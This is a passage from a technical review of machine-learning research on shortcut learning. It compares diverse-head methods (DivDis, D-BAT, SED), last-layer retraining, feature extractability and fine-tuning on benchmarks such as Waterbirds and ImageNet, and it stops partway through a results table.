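The gradient penalty stopped working when the heads shared a backbone. Sixteen separate networks found useful signals in all four pictures, but sixteen heads on one backbone relied on the digit again, and doubling the number of heads did not help. The backbone was a tiny network of about 3,400 weights, trained along with its heads, so it could learn only digit features and leave the heads nothing else to use. Pagliardini and colleagues describe a similar failure in an older method that pushes two heads' weights apart. There, the encoder can learn a representation that lets both heads satisfy the penalty while relying on the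 same information. A frozen backbone cannot adapt in this way, although it may already hold redundant copies of a feature.

With the DivDis loss, four heads sharing a network matched sixteen separate networks trained with a gradient penalty, using about one fifteenth of the weights (3,496 against 54,304). However, DivDis also trained on unlabeled collages in which the four pictures varied independently, while the gradient penalty used only the training collages, in which the four pictures always agree. This comparison, too, lacks separate networks trained with the DivDis loss, so it can't distinguish the effect of the loss from the effect of sharing.

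The gradient penalty may also have done so badly on Waterbirds because the images were large. In the same appendix, Lee and colleagues report that 16 separate networks in their implementation reached 86.3% on house numbers when each collage was 16 pixels wide, but only 49.6%, which is chance, at 32 pixels. They attribute the drop to the penalty's sensitivity to the number of input dimensions. If they are right, the 33.4% on full-sized bird photographs reflects a weakness of this penalty and is not evidence against separate networks in general.

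### Separate networks that train to disagree

D-BAT includes the missing kind of experiment, though on other data. In the MNIST-CIFAR task, each image joins a handwritten 0 or 1 to a photograph of a car or truck, and in training the digit and the vehicle always predict the same label. Pagliardini and colleagues trained two small convolutional networks one after the other, from random weights and with no shared parts. In the test data, the label followed the vehicle and the digit was random. Ordinary training scored 50.0%, which is chance, and the better D-BAT network scored 73.3%. In Lee and colleagues' version of the task, DivDis reached a little over 75% with a shared backbone.

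These results are close enough that neither sharing nor pretraining seems necessary for finding the harder rule, at least on tiny images. On a similar task that paired digits with clothing, D-BAT raised accuracy from 52.9% to 94.8%.

The disagreement data mattered more than the architecture. The 73.3% score came with disagreement images of cars and trucks drawn from the test distribution. When Pagliardini and colleagues replaced the vehicles with other categories, such as frogs and cats, the score fell to 58.0%. Networks can differ in their predictions on frog images in many ways that don't help distinguish cars from trucks.

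Camelyon17 tests whether a model can recognize tumors in slides of lymph-node tissue from a hospital absent from the training data. D-BAT (Pagliardini et al.) and DivDis (Lee et al.) both used the benchmark's unlabeled validation images as disagreement data. D-BAT's separate ResNet-50s reached 88.8% accuracy (standard deviation 1.4 points), and DivDis's heads on a shared network reached 90.4% (spread 1.8 points). The difference is about the size of the variation between runs, and the methods also used different losses and different ways of choosing the final model. The result is therefore only weak evidence that shared and separate networks do equally well, and it does not support the claim that sharing finds better hypotheses.

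D-BAT did even better, reaching 93.1%, when the unlabeled images used as disagreement data came from the test hospital. Changing the source of these images raised its score by 4.3 points, more than twice the difference between the methods.

D-BAT raised average accuracy from 86.0% to 88.7% on the ordinary version of Waterbirds, which includes counterexamples. This result can't be compared with DivDis's worst-group accuracy of 82.4% on the fully correlated version.

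Training separate networks takes more compute. Pagliardini and colleagues needed about two weeks on a data-center graphics card for hyperparameter search and training on Camelyon17, Waterbirds and an object-recognition benchmark. Heads on stored features don't need a graphics card, so someone with a fixed compute budget can try many more objectives, seeds and weights. That is an advantage even if each head is no more likely to find the intended rule.

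It is also unsettled whether to train the models one at a time or together. Pagliardini and colleagues prefer one at a time, but the supplement to *Evading the Simplicity Bias* reports that training all the models together, with a gradient penalty on every pair, worked much better. When the models were trained in sequence with this penalty, each one differed only slightly from the one before. On the collages, a new model would switch to another pixel of the digit and never use the other pictures.

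Both findings can be right, since the objectives differ. A model can reduce gradient overlap by relying on a neighboring pixel instead, but if both pixels belong to the digit, its predictions stay the same, and D-BAT would still penalize it. Heads on a frozen backbone can be trained together or in sequence with little computation. If the backbone is also updated, training the heads in sequence is awkward, because fitting the second head changes the features that the first head uses.

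### Diverse heads on frozen pretrained features

Teney and colleagues' main tests on photographs use frozen, pretrained features. The Biased Activity Recognition dataset has six activities, each tied to a setting in the training images. For example, people climb on rock in training and on ice in the test set. Teney and colleagues attached 64 small multilayer heads to a frozen ResNet-50 and compared ordinary training from different seeds with training under the gradient penalty.

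| 64 heads on a frozen ResNet-50 | Average head | Averaged predictions | Best head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different seeds | 62.0% | 63.1% | 64.9% |
| Spectral decoupling | 64.3% | 65.2% | 67.0% |
| Gradient penalty | 64.4% | 66.1% | 67.1% |

The best head improved by 2.2 points, a small fraction of what the same idea gained on the collages, and diversity may not be the cause. Spectral decoupling, which penalizes large output scores in each head separately and doesn't reward heads for differing, reached 67.0% with its best head. The gradient penalty has a clearer lead, of 0.9 points, when the heads' predictions are averaged. Teney and colleagues argue that the gradient penalty's main benefit is the range of heads it produces, since a fixed regularizer may not suit a given task.

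The features may be one cause of the smaller gain. On the collages, the classifiers read raw pixels, so the penalty could push them toward different parts of the image, and gradient maps confirmed that they had specialized this way. A ResNet averages its features over the whole image before passing them to the heads. According to the supplement, the penalty then compares heads only across feature channels, without information about location. If one channel responds to both climbers and cliffs, a head can't use their locations to separate them.

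Results were similar on PACS, a benchmark with photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. Teney and colleagues trained on three styles and tested on the fourth. Across the four styles, the best of 64 ResNet-18 models scored 84.2% with the penalty and 82.9% without it. The penalty made the models' scores vary much more, in both directions, and the best score in a collection tends to rise with this variation even if no model has learned a meaningfully better rule.

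To check that their best score on PACS paintings was not just luck, Teney and colleagues tested the model that achieved it on detecting horses and people in a different dataset. Its AUC was 79.7%, against 74.6% for the best model trained without the penalty. This is better evidence than the PACS score because they did not use the second dataset to select the model. However, selecting the model still required labeled test images.

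On the collages, the average rose from 73.7% with 8 models to 78.5% with 96, although most models still learned the easier pictures. However, Benoit and colleagues found that in practice adding hypotheses did not fix the failures of disagreement methods.

Teney and colleagues did not train complete networks under the same penalty. In the supplement, they cite limited computing resources (they ran every experiment on a laptop) and mention fully replicated models as a possible extension. That extension would be the upper right cell of the two-by-two table, for pretrained networks.

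### SED on ImageNet

The largest test of diverse heads on a frozen backbone uses ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million labeled training photographs in 1,000 classes. Rubinstein and colleagues started from DeiT-3, an image transformer pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes. Each ensemble member was a separate copy of the last two layers, and all earlier layers stayed frozen.

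ImageNet has no obvious set of unlabeled images on which members ought to disagree, so SED uses the training images themselves, with more weight on the hard ones. The weight of image $n$ is

$$a_n = \frac{\ell_n}{\bar\ell^{\,2}},$$

where $\ell_n$ is the cross-entropy of the ensemble's combined prediction on that image and $\bar\ell$ is the average over the batch. Suppose the average loss is 0.5 and one image has a loss of 2. Its weight is $2/0.25 = 8$. Early in training, when the average might be 5, an image that is also four times as hard as the average has a loss of 20 and a weight of only $20/25 = 0.8$. So members start disagreeing in earnest once they have learned most of the labels, and mainly about images that the ensemble still gets wrong.

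This conflicts with the ordinary loss, which rewards every member for giving the correct label on those same images. A constant sets the balance between the two. Rubinstein and colleagues counted how many different classes five members predicted for each image. On lightly corrupted ImageNet photographs, members that differed only in their random seeds predicted 1.09 different classes on average, while SED with a high constant gave 5.00, the maximum.

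The 5.00 is not evidence of five hypotheses that fit the training data, because the same SED ensemble also gave 5.00 distinct predictions on ordinary validation photographs, where its accuracy was 1.0%. If five members give five different answers, at most one of them can be right, so the average member can be right at most 20% of the time. Rubinstein and colleagues report this ensemble because, of those they trained, it best distinguished corrupted photographs from clean ones, and they acknowledge the loss of accuracy.

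Another SED ensemble, chosen for its ability to detect unfamiliar kinds of object, kept 82.9% accuracy on ordinary photographs, against 85.4% for a single model, and averaged only 1.36 distinct predictions per image. On OpenImages-O, which shows things outside the 1,000 ImageNet classes, it averaged 4.11, compared with 1.23 for five seeds. Members that mostly agree on familiar images and disagree on new ones count as distinct hypotheses. But no ImageNet label is correct for an OpenImages-O image, so there is no way to test which member is right. This kind of disagreement is useful for detecting unfamiliar inputs but can't show whether the heads include a better classifier.

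The older objectives, D-BAT and DivDis, added almost no diversity in the same setting. Rubinstein and colleagues reimplemented both on the frozen backbone, with unlabeled images as disagreement data, and each gave 1.04 distinct predictions on lightly corrupted photographs, slightly fewer than random seeds gave. ImageNet may leave less room for disagreement than Waterbirds does. Lee and colleagues point out that DivDis will not produce diverse functions if only one function can fit the training data well. ImageNet has a million labeled photographs in many settings, so few images may have labels that a shortcut explains as well as the object does. The frozen features may also make one rule much easier to express than any other.

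Rubinstein and colleagues call their baseline, whose members differ only in random seed, a deep ensemble, a term that usually means separately trained networks. To match SED's compute, they trained only the last two layers of each member on the same frozen backbone. The comparison therefore varies the training objective on a shared backbone and includes no separately trained networks.

Two smaller experiments help show how much of the network must be trainable. With only the last layer trained, SED classified shifted images about as well as with two layers but was worse at detecting unfamiliar ones (an AUC of 0.928 against 0.941 on OpenImages-O). Rubinstein and colleagues suggest that members are drawn toward similar weights because the single-layer problem is convex apart from the disagreement term. With a weaker backbone, a ResNet-18 frozen up to its last layer, diversification did not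 improve accuracy on ImageNet-R, a test set of paintings, cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet objects. SED and a seeds-only ensemble both scored 20.8%.

### Why averaging gains more than selection

With the DeiT-3 backbone, SED improved accuracy on ImageNet-R mainly through averaging its members' predictions. A single model scored 44.7%. The best of five SED members, chosen with the test labels, scored about 45%, no better than the best member of an ordinary ensemble with varied hyperparameters (45.4%). Averaging the predictions of the five SED members gave 48.7%, against 46.5% for the ordinary ensemble. With 50 members, the averaged scores were 53.8% for SED and 48.5% for the ordinary ensemble.

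Selection can do no better than the best single member, so it helps when one member follows a better rule than the others on nearly every image. Averaging helps when members make different mistakes, even if they are all equally poor. Suppose five members misclassify a cartoon of a lion, each giving lion a probability of 0.3 and a different wrong animal 0.4. In the average, lion keeps its 0.3 while each wrong animal drops to about 0.08, so the combined answer is correct. (Rubinstein and colleagues average the raw class scores instead of the probabilities, which gives the same answer here.) If all five members had favored the same wrong animal, the average would have been wrong too.

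SED's objective scatters mistakes in this way because it rewards members for lowering the probability of each other's top answer on images the ensemble gets wrong. Its averaged score can therefore rise by several points even if no member learns a rule that generalizes better to paintings and cartoons.

The disagreement term may not account for all of the gain, either. In the appendix, Rubinstein and colleagues varied how many members SED compares in each batch. Averaged accuracy on ImageNet-R was 48.1% with the usual single random pair. Comparing all five members every time gave 44.9%, practically the same as a single model, and lengthened an epoch from 53 to 585 seconds. The researchers also noticed that random pairing sometimes creates diversity without the disagreement term, possibly because the members then learn from different batches. Testing random pairing without the disagreement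 term on the same test sets would show how much of the gain comes from random pairing alone.

Rubinstein and colleagues trained ensembles of four on the ordinary version of Waterbirds, which includes some counterexamples, and selection achieved the highest worst-group accuracy.

| Four members, Waterbirds | Best member | Averaged predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Random seeds only | 76.5% | 72.0% |
| DivDis | 87.2% | 78.3% |
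| D-BAT | 78.3% | 78.3% |
| SED | 83.5% | 80.6% |

This dataset has one known shortcut, the background, and a head that ignores it does better on every bird that matters. Averaging that head with three that still use the background dilutes the desired rule, which would explain why DivDis loses 8.9 points when its heads are combined. The best DivDis member also beat the best of four random seeds by 10.7 points, so on this dataset the disagreement objective found something that seeds alone did not. However, these scores come from selection with the test labels, and the training data contained counterexamples to the shortcut, so they do not show whether the heads could have learned to use the bird without those counterexamples.

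## Which features a pretrained network holds, and which of them a new head uses

A head on a frozen backbone can classify Waterbirds by the bird only if the backbone's features describe the bird. Many researchers now assume that they usually do, and that ordinary training gives the intended feature too little weight. The standard check is to train a new head on labeled examples in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label. If the new head does well, the features were already good enough.

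### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, turned this check into a method called Deep Feature Reweighting. They trained a whole network normally on the biased data, then replaced its last layer with one fitted by logistic regression on a small held-out set in which every combination of label and shortcut appears equally often.

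The held-out set was small compared with the number of features, so Kirichenko and colleagues added a penalty that pushes many weights to exactly zero. They also repeated the fit on ten random balanced subsets and averaged the weights. The table shows worst-group accuracy before and after the fit, along with the accuracy of Group DRO, which needs the shortcut labeled on every training example.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | New last layer | Group DRO |
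|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% |
| CelebA, blond hair | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% |

In CelebA the shortcut is gender, and blond men make up only 1% of the training images. The new layer lowers average accuracy (from 95.3% to 91.3% on CelebA) because the shortcut helps on data that resembles the training set.

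These datasets all contain some counterexamples. Kirichenko and colleagues built a version of Waterbirds with none, so that background and bird type were completely correlated. Worst-group accuracy fell to 38.4%. When they pasted the test birds onto plain gray, the same network reached 94%, close to the 94.7% of a network trained on balanced backgrounds. It could recognize the birds, but the background had outweighed that information in its predictions.

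Pretraining on ImageNet probably explains much of this, since the network had already seen many birds. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained a small network without pretraining on two-part images like those in the D-BAT experiments, with a handwritten 0 or 1 above a harder digit, a piece of clothing or a vehicle. When the two parts were perfectly correlated, the network scored 0% on the worst group in all three versions. A new last layer fitted to balanced data recovered the harder digits and the clothing with high accuracy, but not the vehicles. It recovered the vehicles too when 1% of the network's training images broke this correlation.

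A network can fail to learn the intended feature if the shortcut is much simpler and never wrong. DivDis and D-BAT both scored well above chance on the digit-and-vehicle task, but they also trained the layers below the head, so those layers could learn a vehicle feature.

Unlike diverse heads on a frozen backbone, Deep Feature Reweighting trains its backbone on the biased task data before adding the new head, so the numbers in the table were not measured on frozen pretrained features. It also trains the new head on balanced labels, which in effect identify the right feature. Diverse heads train without such labels, so a retrained last layer gives a rough upper bound on what they could achieve on the same features.

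### The base model matters more than the training method

Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, used the same procedure to study where good features come from. On Waterbirds, ordinary training reached 68.8% worst-group accuracy and Group DRO reached 90.6%. After they retrained the last layer of both networks, the scores were 91.1% and 90.0%, respectively. Group DRO had produced a better last layer on top of equally good features. Across all their datasets, no robust training method beat ordinary training by more than 1 to 2 points once both had a new last layer.

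Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, followed the same pattern. On CelebA, networks trained without it had the lowest worst-group accuracy before last-layer retraining, about 5 points below the best setting, but the highest afterward.

The choice of pretrained model made a much larger difference. Izmailov and colleagues trained 78 models each on Waterbirds and CelebA, and 40 each on satellite images and chest X-rays. Except on the X-rays, models that did better on ordinary test data also recovered more after last-layer retraining, and the relationship was roughly linear. ConvNeXt Large, a convolutional network pretrained on the 22,000-class version of ImageNet, reached 97.2% on Waterbirds.

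Izmailov and colleagues also tested backbones without training them on the task, which is the case that matters when the backbone is frozen. With a new last layer fitted to balanced data, a ResNet-50 pretrained only on ImageNet reached 88.2% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, compared with 92.9% when the backbone was first trained on Waterbirds. For ConvNeXt Large, training the backbone made almost no difference (94.0% against 94.3%). The researchers note that many Waterbirds species are classes in the larger ImageNet, and they advise against using Waterbirds as a main test of feature learning.

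Frozen features were weaker elsewhere. The best reported frozen result on CelebA was 88.3%, against 92.2% for the best backbone trained on CelebA. On the satellite images and X-rays, which look little like ImageNet photographs, training the backbone improved every model. So "usually present" fairly describes the features for familiar objects in photographs, but it becomes less accurate the further the task is from the pretraining data.

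### Later work on the limits of the last layer

Last-layer retraining seemed to help even when the held-out data had the same imbalance as the training data, which suggested that a fresh head is useful in itself. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) tested their initial hypothesis that features of the training examples shrink toward their class averages during training, while features of held-out examples stay spread out and give a better boundary. Their measurements on four benchmarks did not support this, because the shrinking did not seem to occur within the usual number of training passes.

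Retraining the head on held-out data greatly improved worst-group accuracy when the groups were better balanced than in the training data, but brought no improvement over ordinary training when the mix of groups was the same. Starting a head over on data with the same bias therefore helps no more than changing the random seed. Methods that appeared to work without group labels balanced the groups indirectly, for instance by giving more weight to examples the first network got wrong.

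A last layer also can't always separate two features cleanly. In *Deep Attention Reweighting*, Chew and Wang (2026) studied images that combine a digit and a vehicle. They replaced one half of an image with the same half of another image and measured what share of the resulting change in output came from the vehicle. This share was 69.9% after ordinary training on the biased data and rose to only 81.6% after last-layer retraining, compared with 95.6% for a network trained on data with no shortcut.

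Chew and Wang trace the problem to global average pooling, which averages over image locations and may also have limited the gradient penalty on a frozen ResNet. Before the averaging, a single channel often responded to the digit in one place and to the vehicle in another. Afterward, a head can separate the two only if another channel responds to them in different proportions, so that the head can subtract one channel from the other.

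Chew and Wang replaced the averaging step with a small attention module that learns which locations to weight, and trained it with the new head on balanced data. The vehicle's share rose to 95.2%. Keeping the averaging and retraining the last convolutional layer along with the head had reached 85.7%.

Vision transformers seem to mix features less. In *Learning Diverse Features in Vision Transformers for Improved Generalization*, Nicolicioiu, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2023) examined attention heads, which are internal components of a transformer, not classifiers. On images that combine a digit and a vehicle, some attention heads tracked the vehicle and others the digit. Keeping only the best attention head raised accuracy from 56.9% to 64.4% on these images and from 83.4% to 85.7% on Waterbirds. These gains are modest, and choosing the attention head required labeled images from the shifted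 setting.

Diverse heads attached to the final layer may also miss features that the same frozen network holds in earlier layers. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, argue that networks sometimes discard important attributes before the last layer. They fitted the new classifier to features selected from all layers and report significant gains in worst-group accuracy. *Layer by layer, module by module* (2026) reports that in pretrained vision transformers, intermediate layers give more robust linear classifiers than the final layer when the new task's images differ from the pretraining images. *Where meaning lives* (2026) measured how well linear classifiers could read 58 properties of words from each layer of ten transformer language models, and the final layer was never the best.

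### Which readable feature wins

When the features describe both the animal and the ground, a head trained on underspecified data still learns some mixture of the two. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) proposed that the mixture in a fine-tuned language model can be predicted from how easily a classifier can extract each feature after pretraining and how much evidence the training data contains against the shortcut.

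They measure ease of extraction with *minimum description length* (MDL), the number of bits needed to transmit a feature's labels to someone who already has the inputs. The sender transmits the labels in blocks. Before each block, both sides train a classifier on the labels sent so far, and each new label then takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, where $p$ is the probability the classifier gave to the correct label.

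Take 1,000 yes-or-no labels and two features that a classifier can eventually detect with 99% confidence. For one, the classifier needs 100 examples, so the total is about 100 bits for the guessing phase plus 13 for the rest. For the other it needs 800, and the total is about 803 bits. Accuracy at the end is identical, but the first feature is about seven times as easy to extract. Lovering and colleagues compare a shortcut $s$ with an intended, or target, feature $t$ through the ratio

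$$\frac{\text{MDL}(s)}{\text{MDL}(t)},$$

which is above 1 when the intended feature is easier. The evidence against the shortcut is the share of training examples in which the shortcut appears without the intended feature. Complete correlation corresponds to a share of zero.

They began with an artificial task, in which a small network classified sequences of ten numbers and the shortcut was the presence of the number 2. When the intended rule was the presence of the number 1, which is just as easy to detect, the network made no errors once 0.1% of the training examples were counterexamples. When the intended rule was that the first and last numbers match, which had a ratio of about 0.001, the network kept using the shortcut even when a large part of the training data contradicted it.

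Lovering and colleagues then built 20 datasets of simple English sentences, where the task was to judge whether a sentence is grammatical. In one, the intended feature was that the verb agrees with its subject, and the shortcut was that the noun just before the verb is singular. Each training set began with 2,000 sentences in which both features were present or both absent. They included counterexamples at seven rates from 0% to 50%, fine-tuned each model, and recorded the lowest rate at which it classified almost perfectly (an F-score above 0.99).

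The easier the intended feature was to extract relative to the shortcut, the fewer counterexamples the model needed. The rank correlation between relative extractability and the number of counterexamples needed was −0.82 for BERT, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2, the weakest of the five models' correlations. In most cases, the ratio of the two features' extractability predicted behavior better than the extractability of either feature alone. When the intended feature was easier to extract, models followed it even without counterexamples. So when the two features are perfectly correlated in the training data, pretraining can lead a model to use either the intended feature or the shortcut.

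The models date from 2018 to 2020 and are tiny by current standards, and Lovering and colleagues say they did not establish that extractability causes the behavior. They also trained all of the network's weights when they measured MDL, so their measure describes how easily a feature can be learned starting from the pretrained network. That is a looser condition than being easy for a linear head to read from frozen features. For a linear head, the corresponding property is the scale at which the backbone encodes each feature. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extends the finding to training with rewards instead of labels.

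### Does freezing rule out too much?

The natural objection to a frozen backbone is that full fine-tuning could build the intended feature if it is missing.

But fine-tuning can also damage features that were already good. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) explains why with a two-layer linear model. In a version with round numbers, let the correct output be $x_1 + x_2$, and let the backbone compute one feature, $b_1x_1 + b_2x_2$, which the head multiplies by $v$. Suppose pretraining found the perfect feature, $b_1 = b_2 = 1$, and every training input has $x_2 = 0$.

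With the backbone frozen, the head learns $v = 1$ and is correct on every input. Suppose instead that both layers are trained from $v = 0$ with tiny steps. No training example involves $x_2$, so $b_2$ stays at 1, while $b_1$ and $v$ grow together until $v\,b_1 = 1$, at $b_1 \approx 1.27$ and $v \approx 0.79$. The training error is then zero, but for the input $(0, 1)$ the model outputs 0.79 instead of 1, because the head has adjusted to a feature that changed for the training inputs but not for the others. Starting the head at $v = 2$ gives 1.82 for the same input. Starting it at $v = 1$ leaves both layers unchanged, which is why Kumar and colleagues recommend training the head alone first, then fine-tuning everything.

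They tested the prediction on ten distribution shifts, such as training on sketches and testing on photographs, or training on satellite images of North America and testing on images of Africa and Europe.

| Average accuracy | Similar test data | Shifted test data |
|---|---|---|
| Linear head on frozen features | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Head first, then fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

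Early stopping did not close the gap. Even when Kumar and colleagues chose the stopping point using the shifted test data, fine-tuning reached 61.3% and the linear head 67.1%.

The result depends on good pretrained features and a large distribution shift. Fine-tuning won on the two test sets designed to closely resemble the training data, and it could also win with features from an older, weaker pretraining method. The theory assumes that pretraining came close to the right features, so it supports freezing the backbone only when the intended feature is present.

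More recent results are mixed. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) finds the opposite ranking on shifted images, with linear heads lowest at 61% and full fine-tuning highest at 73%. Differences in the pretrained models or the training images may explain the conflict, since Kumar and colleagues saw the ranking change with both. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) reports that, in its experiments, the head-first remedy distorted the features about as much as full fine-tuning did. It studies an alternative in which the inner layers learn more slowly than the head.

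Limited evidence suggests that freezing a pretrained language model reduces its reliance on shortcuts. *Belief-Sim* (2026) trained models to predict which demographic groups believe misinformation, then removed a shortcut from the input and counted how often the predicted label changed. Almost no labels changed when only the head was trained, and slightly more changed after full fine-tuning. On one test set, 11% of the fully fine-tuned Qwen model's labels changed, compared with none for the head-only version.

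On Waterbirds, by contrast, Izmailov and colleagues found that fine-tuning the ResNet-50 on biased data raised the recoverable accuracy from 88.2% to 92.9%. But they gave the head balanced labels after fine-tuning the backbone, whereas Kumar and colleagues fit the head to the original training data. Diverse heads are also fit to the original data. Fine-tuning can thus raise the accuracy a head could reach with balanced labels and still produce a worse classifier when only biased labels are available.

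### Testing for a missing, hidden or unused feature

When diverse heads fail to find the intended rule, training three classifiers on the same frozen backbone and measuring their accuracy on balanced test data can help locate the cause. This requires a modest set of labeled examples in which the shortcut and the intended feature vary independently.

| Linear head, balanced labels | Larger probe or earlier layers, balanced labels | Linear head, biased labels | Diagnosis |
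|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | Absent |
| Low | High | Low | Present but hard to read |
| High | High | Low | Readable but not preferred |

A disagreement objective on linear heads can solve only the problem in the last row. If a feature is hard to read, the heads need a hidden layer or a different input, such as an earlier layer or the feature map before averaging. An absent feature requires another backbone or training this one.

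In the two-part images of Kirichenko and colleagues, the clothing feature belongs in the last row because the network scored 0% on the worst group while a linear head trained with balanced labels did well. The vehicle feature under complete correlation belongs in one of the other two rows, but we can't determine which from a linear head alone.

A probe's high score means little if the probe can learn the labels from almost anything. *Rethinking the Construction of Effective Metrics* (2023) recounts experiments in which probes on random representations were nearly as accurate as probes on pretrained ones. The usual safeguard is to add a control task, such as one with arbitrary labels, on which a trustworthy probe should do badly. A low score may only mean that the task is hard or that there are too few labels, so it helps to compare it with the score of a complete network trained on the same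 balanced examples.

Accuracy can also hide large differences in how easy a feature is to extract, as the example with 113 and 803 bits showed, so *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) measures description length instead. As its title indicates, methods meant to reduce a language model's reliance on a shortcut can make the shortcut easier to extract. How easily a feature can be extracted is therefore poor evidence that a model uses it.

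Whether a feature counts as absent depends on the probe. A large enough probe on an early layer amounts to a new network, and with enough labels it could recover almost any feature visible in the image. The linear head in the first column should therefore be replaced with the head the ensemble will use, and the balanced set should be about as large as the labeled data available for training that head.

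## How the choice of pretrained model changes the hypotheses found

Probes can show why heads on one backbone missed the intended rule, but researchers also have to choose the backbone, usually from public pretrained models. Benoit and colleagues tested how much this choice affects the hypotheses that DivDis and D-BAT find. They first proved that disagreement alone does not guarantee finding the intended rule.

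### Diverse hypotheses can all be useless

If two new photographs both show cows, and we write each hypothesis as two digits, with 1 for "cow" and 0 for "camel", the correct hypothesis is 11. The hypotheses 00, 01 and 10 are diverse because 00 disagrees with each of the others on one photograph, and 01 and 10 disagree on both. But each labels at most one photograph correctly, which is no better than guessing.

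Benoit and colleagues generalize this to $n$ new inputs and two classes. They show that there is a set of $2n-1$ hypotheses in which every pair agrees on at most half of the inputs and no hypothesis is right on more than half. With four cows, the truth is 1111 and the seven hypotheses are 0000, 1100, 0011, 1010, 0101, 1001 and 0110. Both methods aim for solutions that meet the condition on pairs, since two independent heads with balanced answers agree on half of the inputs and two D-BAT models agree on as few as possible.

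The proof uses the Hadamard code, a collection of $2n$ binary strings in which any two differ in at least half of their $n$ positions. The true labeling may not be in the collection, so we pick one string and flip the positions where it differs from the true labeling in every string. Flipping the same position in two strings doesn't change whether they differ there, so all the distances stay the same. The chosen string now matches the true labeling, and each of the other $2n-1$ strings is wrong in at least half of its positions.

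The count of $2n-1$ holds when $n$ is a power of 2, for example, but not for every $n$. With three photographs, at most three hypotheses can meet both conditions, not the five that $2n-1$ would give. The conclusion still holds because 100, 010 and 001 are diverse and each gets only one of three cows right. Benoit and colleagues also extend the result to more than two classes when the number of classes $q$ is prime and $n$ is a power of $q$. The set then has $qn-1$ members, none with accuracy above $1/q$.

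A set of 1,024 photographs leaves room for 2,047 useless hypotheses, but published experiments often train only two. Choosing at random among the hypotheses that fit the training data would not work either. If every labeling of 1,000 ambiguous photographs were equally likely, the better of two hypotheses would label about 51% of them correctly, and the best of 64 about 54%. DivDis reached 82.4% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds with two heads, so the *inductive bias* of the network and its training, not disagreement alone, must have led it to a useful rule. Inductive bias is the tendency to learn some rules rather than others that fit the data equally well, and it comes from the architecture, the optimizer and the pretrained weights.

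The proposition guarantees that a useless diverse set exists, but not that training would find it. It also assumes that the network can produce every possible labeling, which a head on frozen features often can't. Suppose the backbone computes only two features. Rotating a linear head's boundary through a full circle then gives at most eight of the 16 possible labelings of four photographs. If the true labeling is one of the eight, at most three useless hypotheses can meet both conditions, compared with seven before. Freezing a backbone therefore removes many useless candidates, but it can also remove the true rule.

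### Disagreement training finds orderly rules, often the wrong ones

Benoit and colleagues used the *agreement score* to see what kind of hypotheses the two methods find. They used a hypothesis to label a set of images, trained two networks on those labels from different random starting weights, and counted how often the networks gave the same answer on new images. The networks mostly agree if the labels follow a rule that the architecture learns readily, and agree less if the labels are random, because then there is no rule for both to learn.

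DivDis and D-BAT were run on two datasets, Waterbirds and CIFAR-10, with networks that had no pretraining. CIFAR-10 consists of small color photographs in ten classes, which were split into two groups of five. The training images were chosen so that an unrelated labeling fit them perfectly.

| Source of the labels | Agreement score, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Agreement score, Waterbirds | Worst-group accuracy, Waterbirds |
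|---|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 0.83 | 100% | 0.84 | 100% |
| Random labels outside the training set | 0.63 | 50% | 0.55 | 50% |
| D-BAT | 0.82 | 60.1% | 0.89 | 25.3% |
| DivDis | 0.81 | 57.3% | 0.91 | 28.9% |

Both methods found wrong rules that a network learns as easily as the true one. Andrei Atanov and co-workers had earlier found many labelings of CIFAR-10 that networks learn well but that match no human category, so there are many wrong rules to find.

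Benoit and colleagues then repeated the Waterbirds experiment with an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50. The agreement score barely changed, at 0.86 for both methods. Worst-group accuracy rose from 25.3% to 59.1% for D-BAT and from 28.9% to 81.3% for DivDis. The hypotheses were already orderly without pretraining, but pretraining changed which ones the methods found.

### Ten starting points on two datasets

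The larger experiment compared ten starting points: two networks with random weights and eight pretrained ones. The architectures were ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. All pretraining used the same ImageNet photographs. *Supervised* pretraining uses the class labels. SwAV, SimCLRv2 and MoCo-v2 use no labels and train the network to respond similarly to altered copies of the same image. MAE (masked autoencoder) hides most of each image and trains the network to fill in the rest, and DINO trains a network to match the output of a slowly changing copy of itself. The "robust" network learned to classify images containing small distortions designed to fool it.

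Benoit and colleagues used the fully correlated version of Waterbirds. Office-Home has photographs and drawings of 65 kinds of everyday object. Its training images were product photographs and clip art, and its test images were ordinary photographs, so the shift is in style, with no planted shortcut. They trained two hypotheses per run and averaged the results over three runs. The D-BAT column gives the second model's result, and the DivDis column gives the result of the better of two heads, chosen by oracle selection.

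| Starting weights | Office-Home, ordinary | Office-Home, D-BAT | Office-Home, DivDis | Waterbirds, ordinary | Waterbirds, D-BAT | Waterbirds, DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, random | 10.4% | 9.5% | 7.0% | 8.6% | 15.0% | 25.0% |
| ViT, random | 5.1% | 8.1% | 9.4% | 13.5% | 8.6% | 7.8% |
| ResNet-50, SwAV | 20.6% | 21.3% | 23.1% | 7.0% | 22.6% | 20.4% |
| ResNet-50, SimCLRv2 | 43.9% | 46.1% | 39.6% | 9.2% | 15.4% | 22.5% |
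| ResNet-50, MoCo-v2 | 25.2% | 27.1% | 28.3% | 35.6% | 36.1% | 49.4% |
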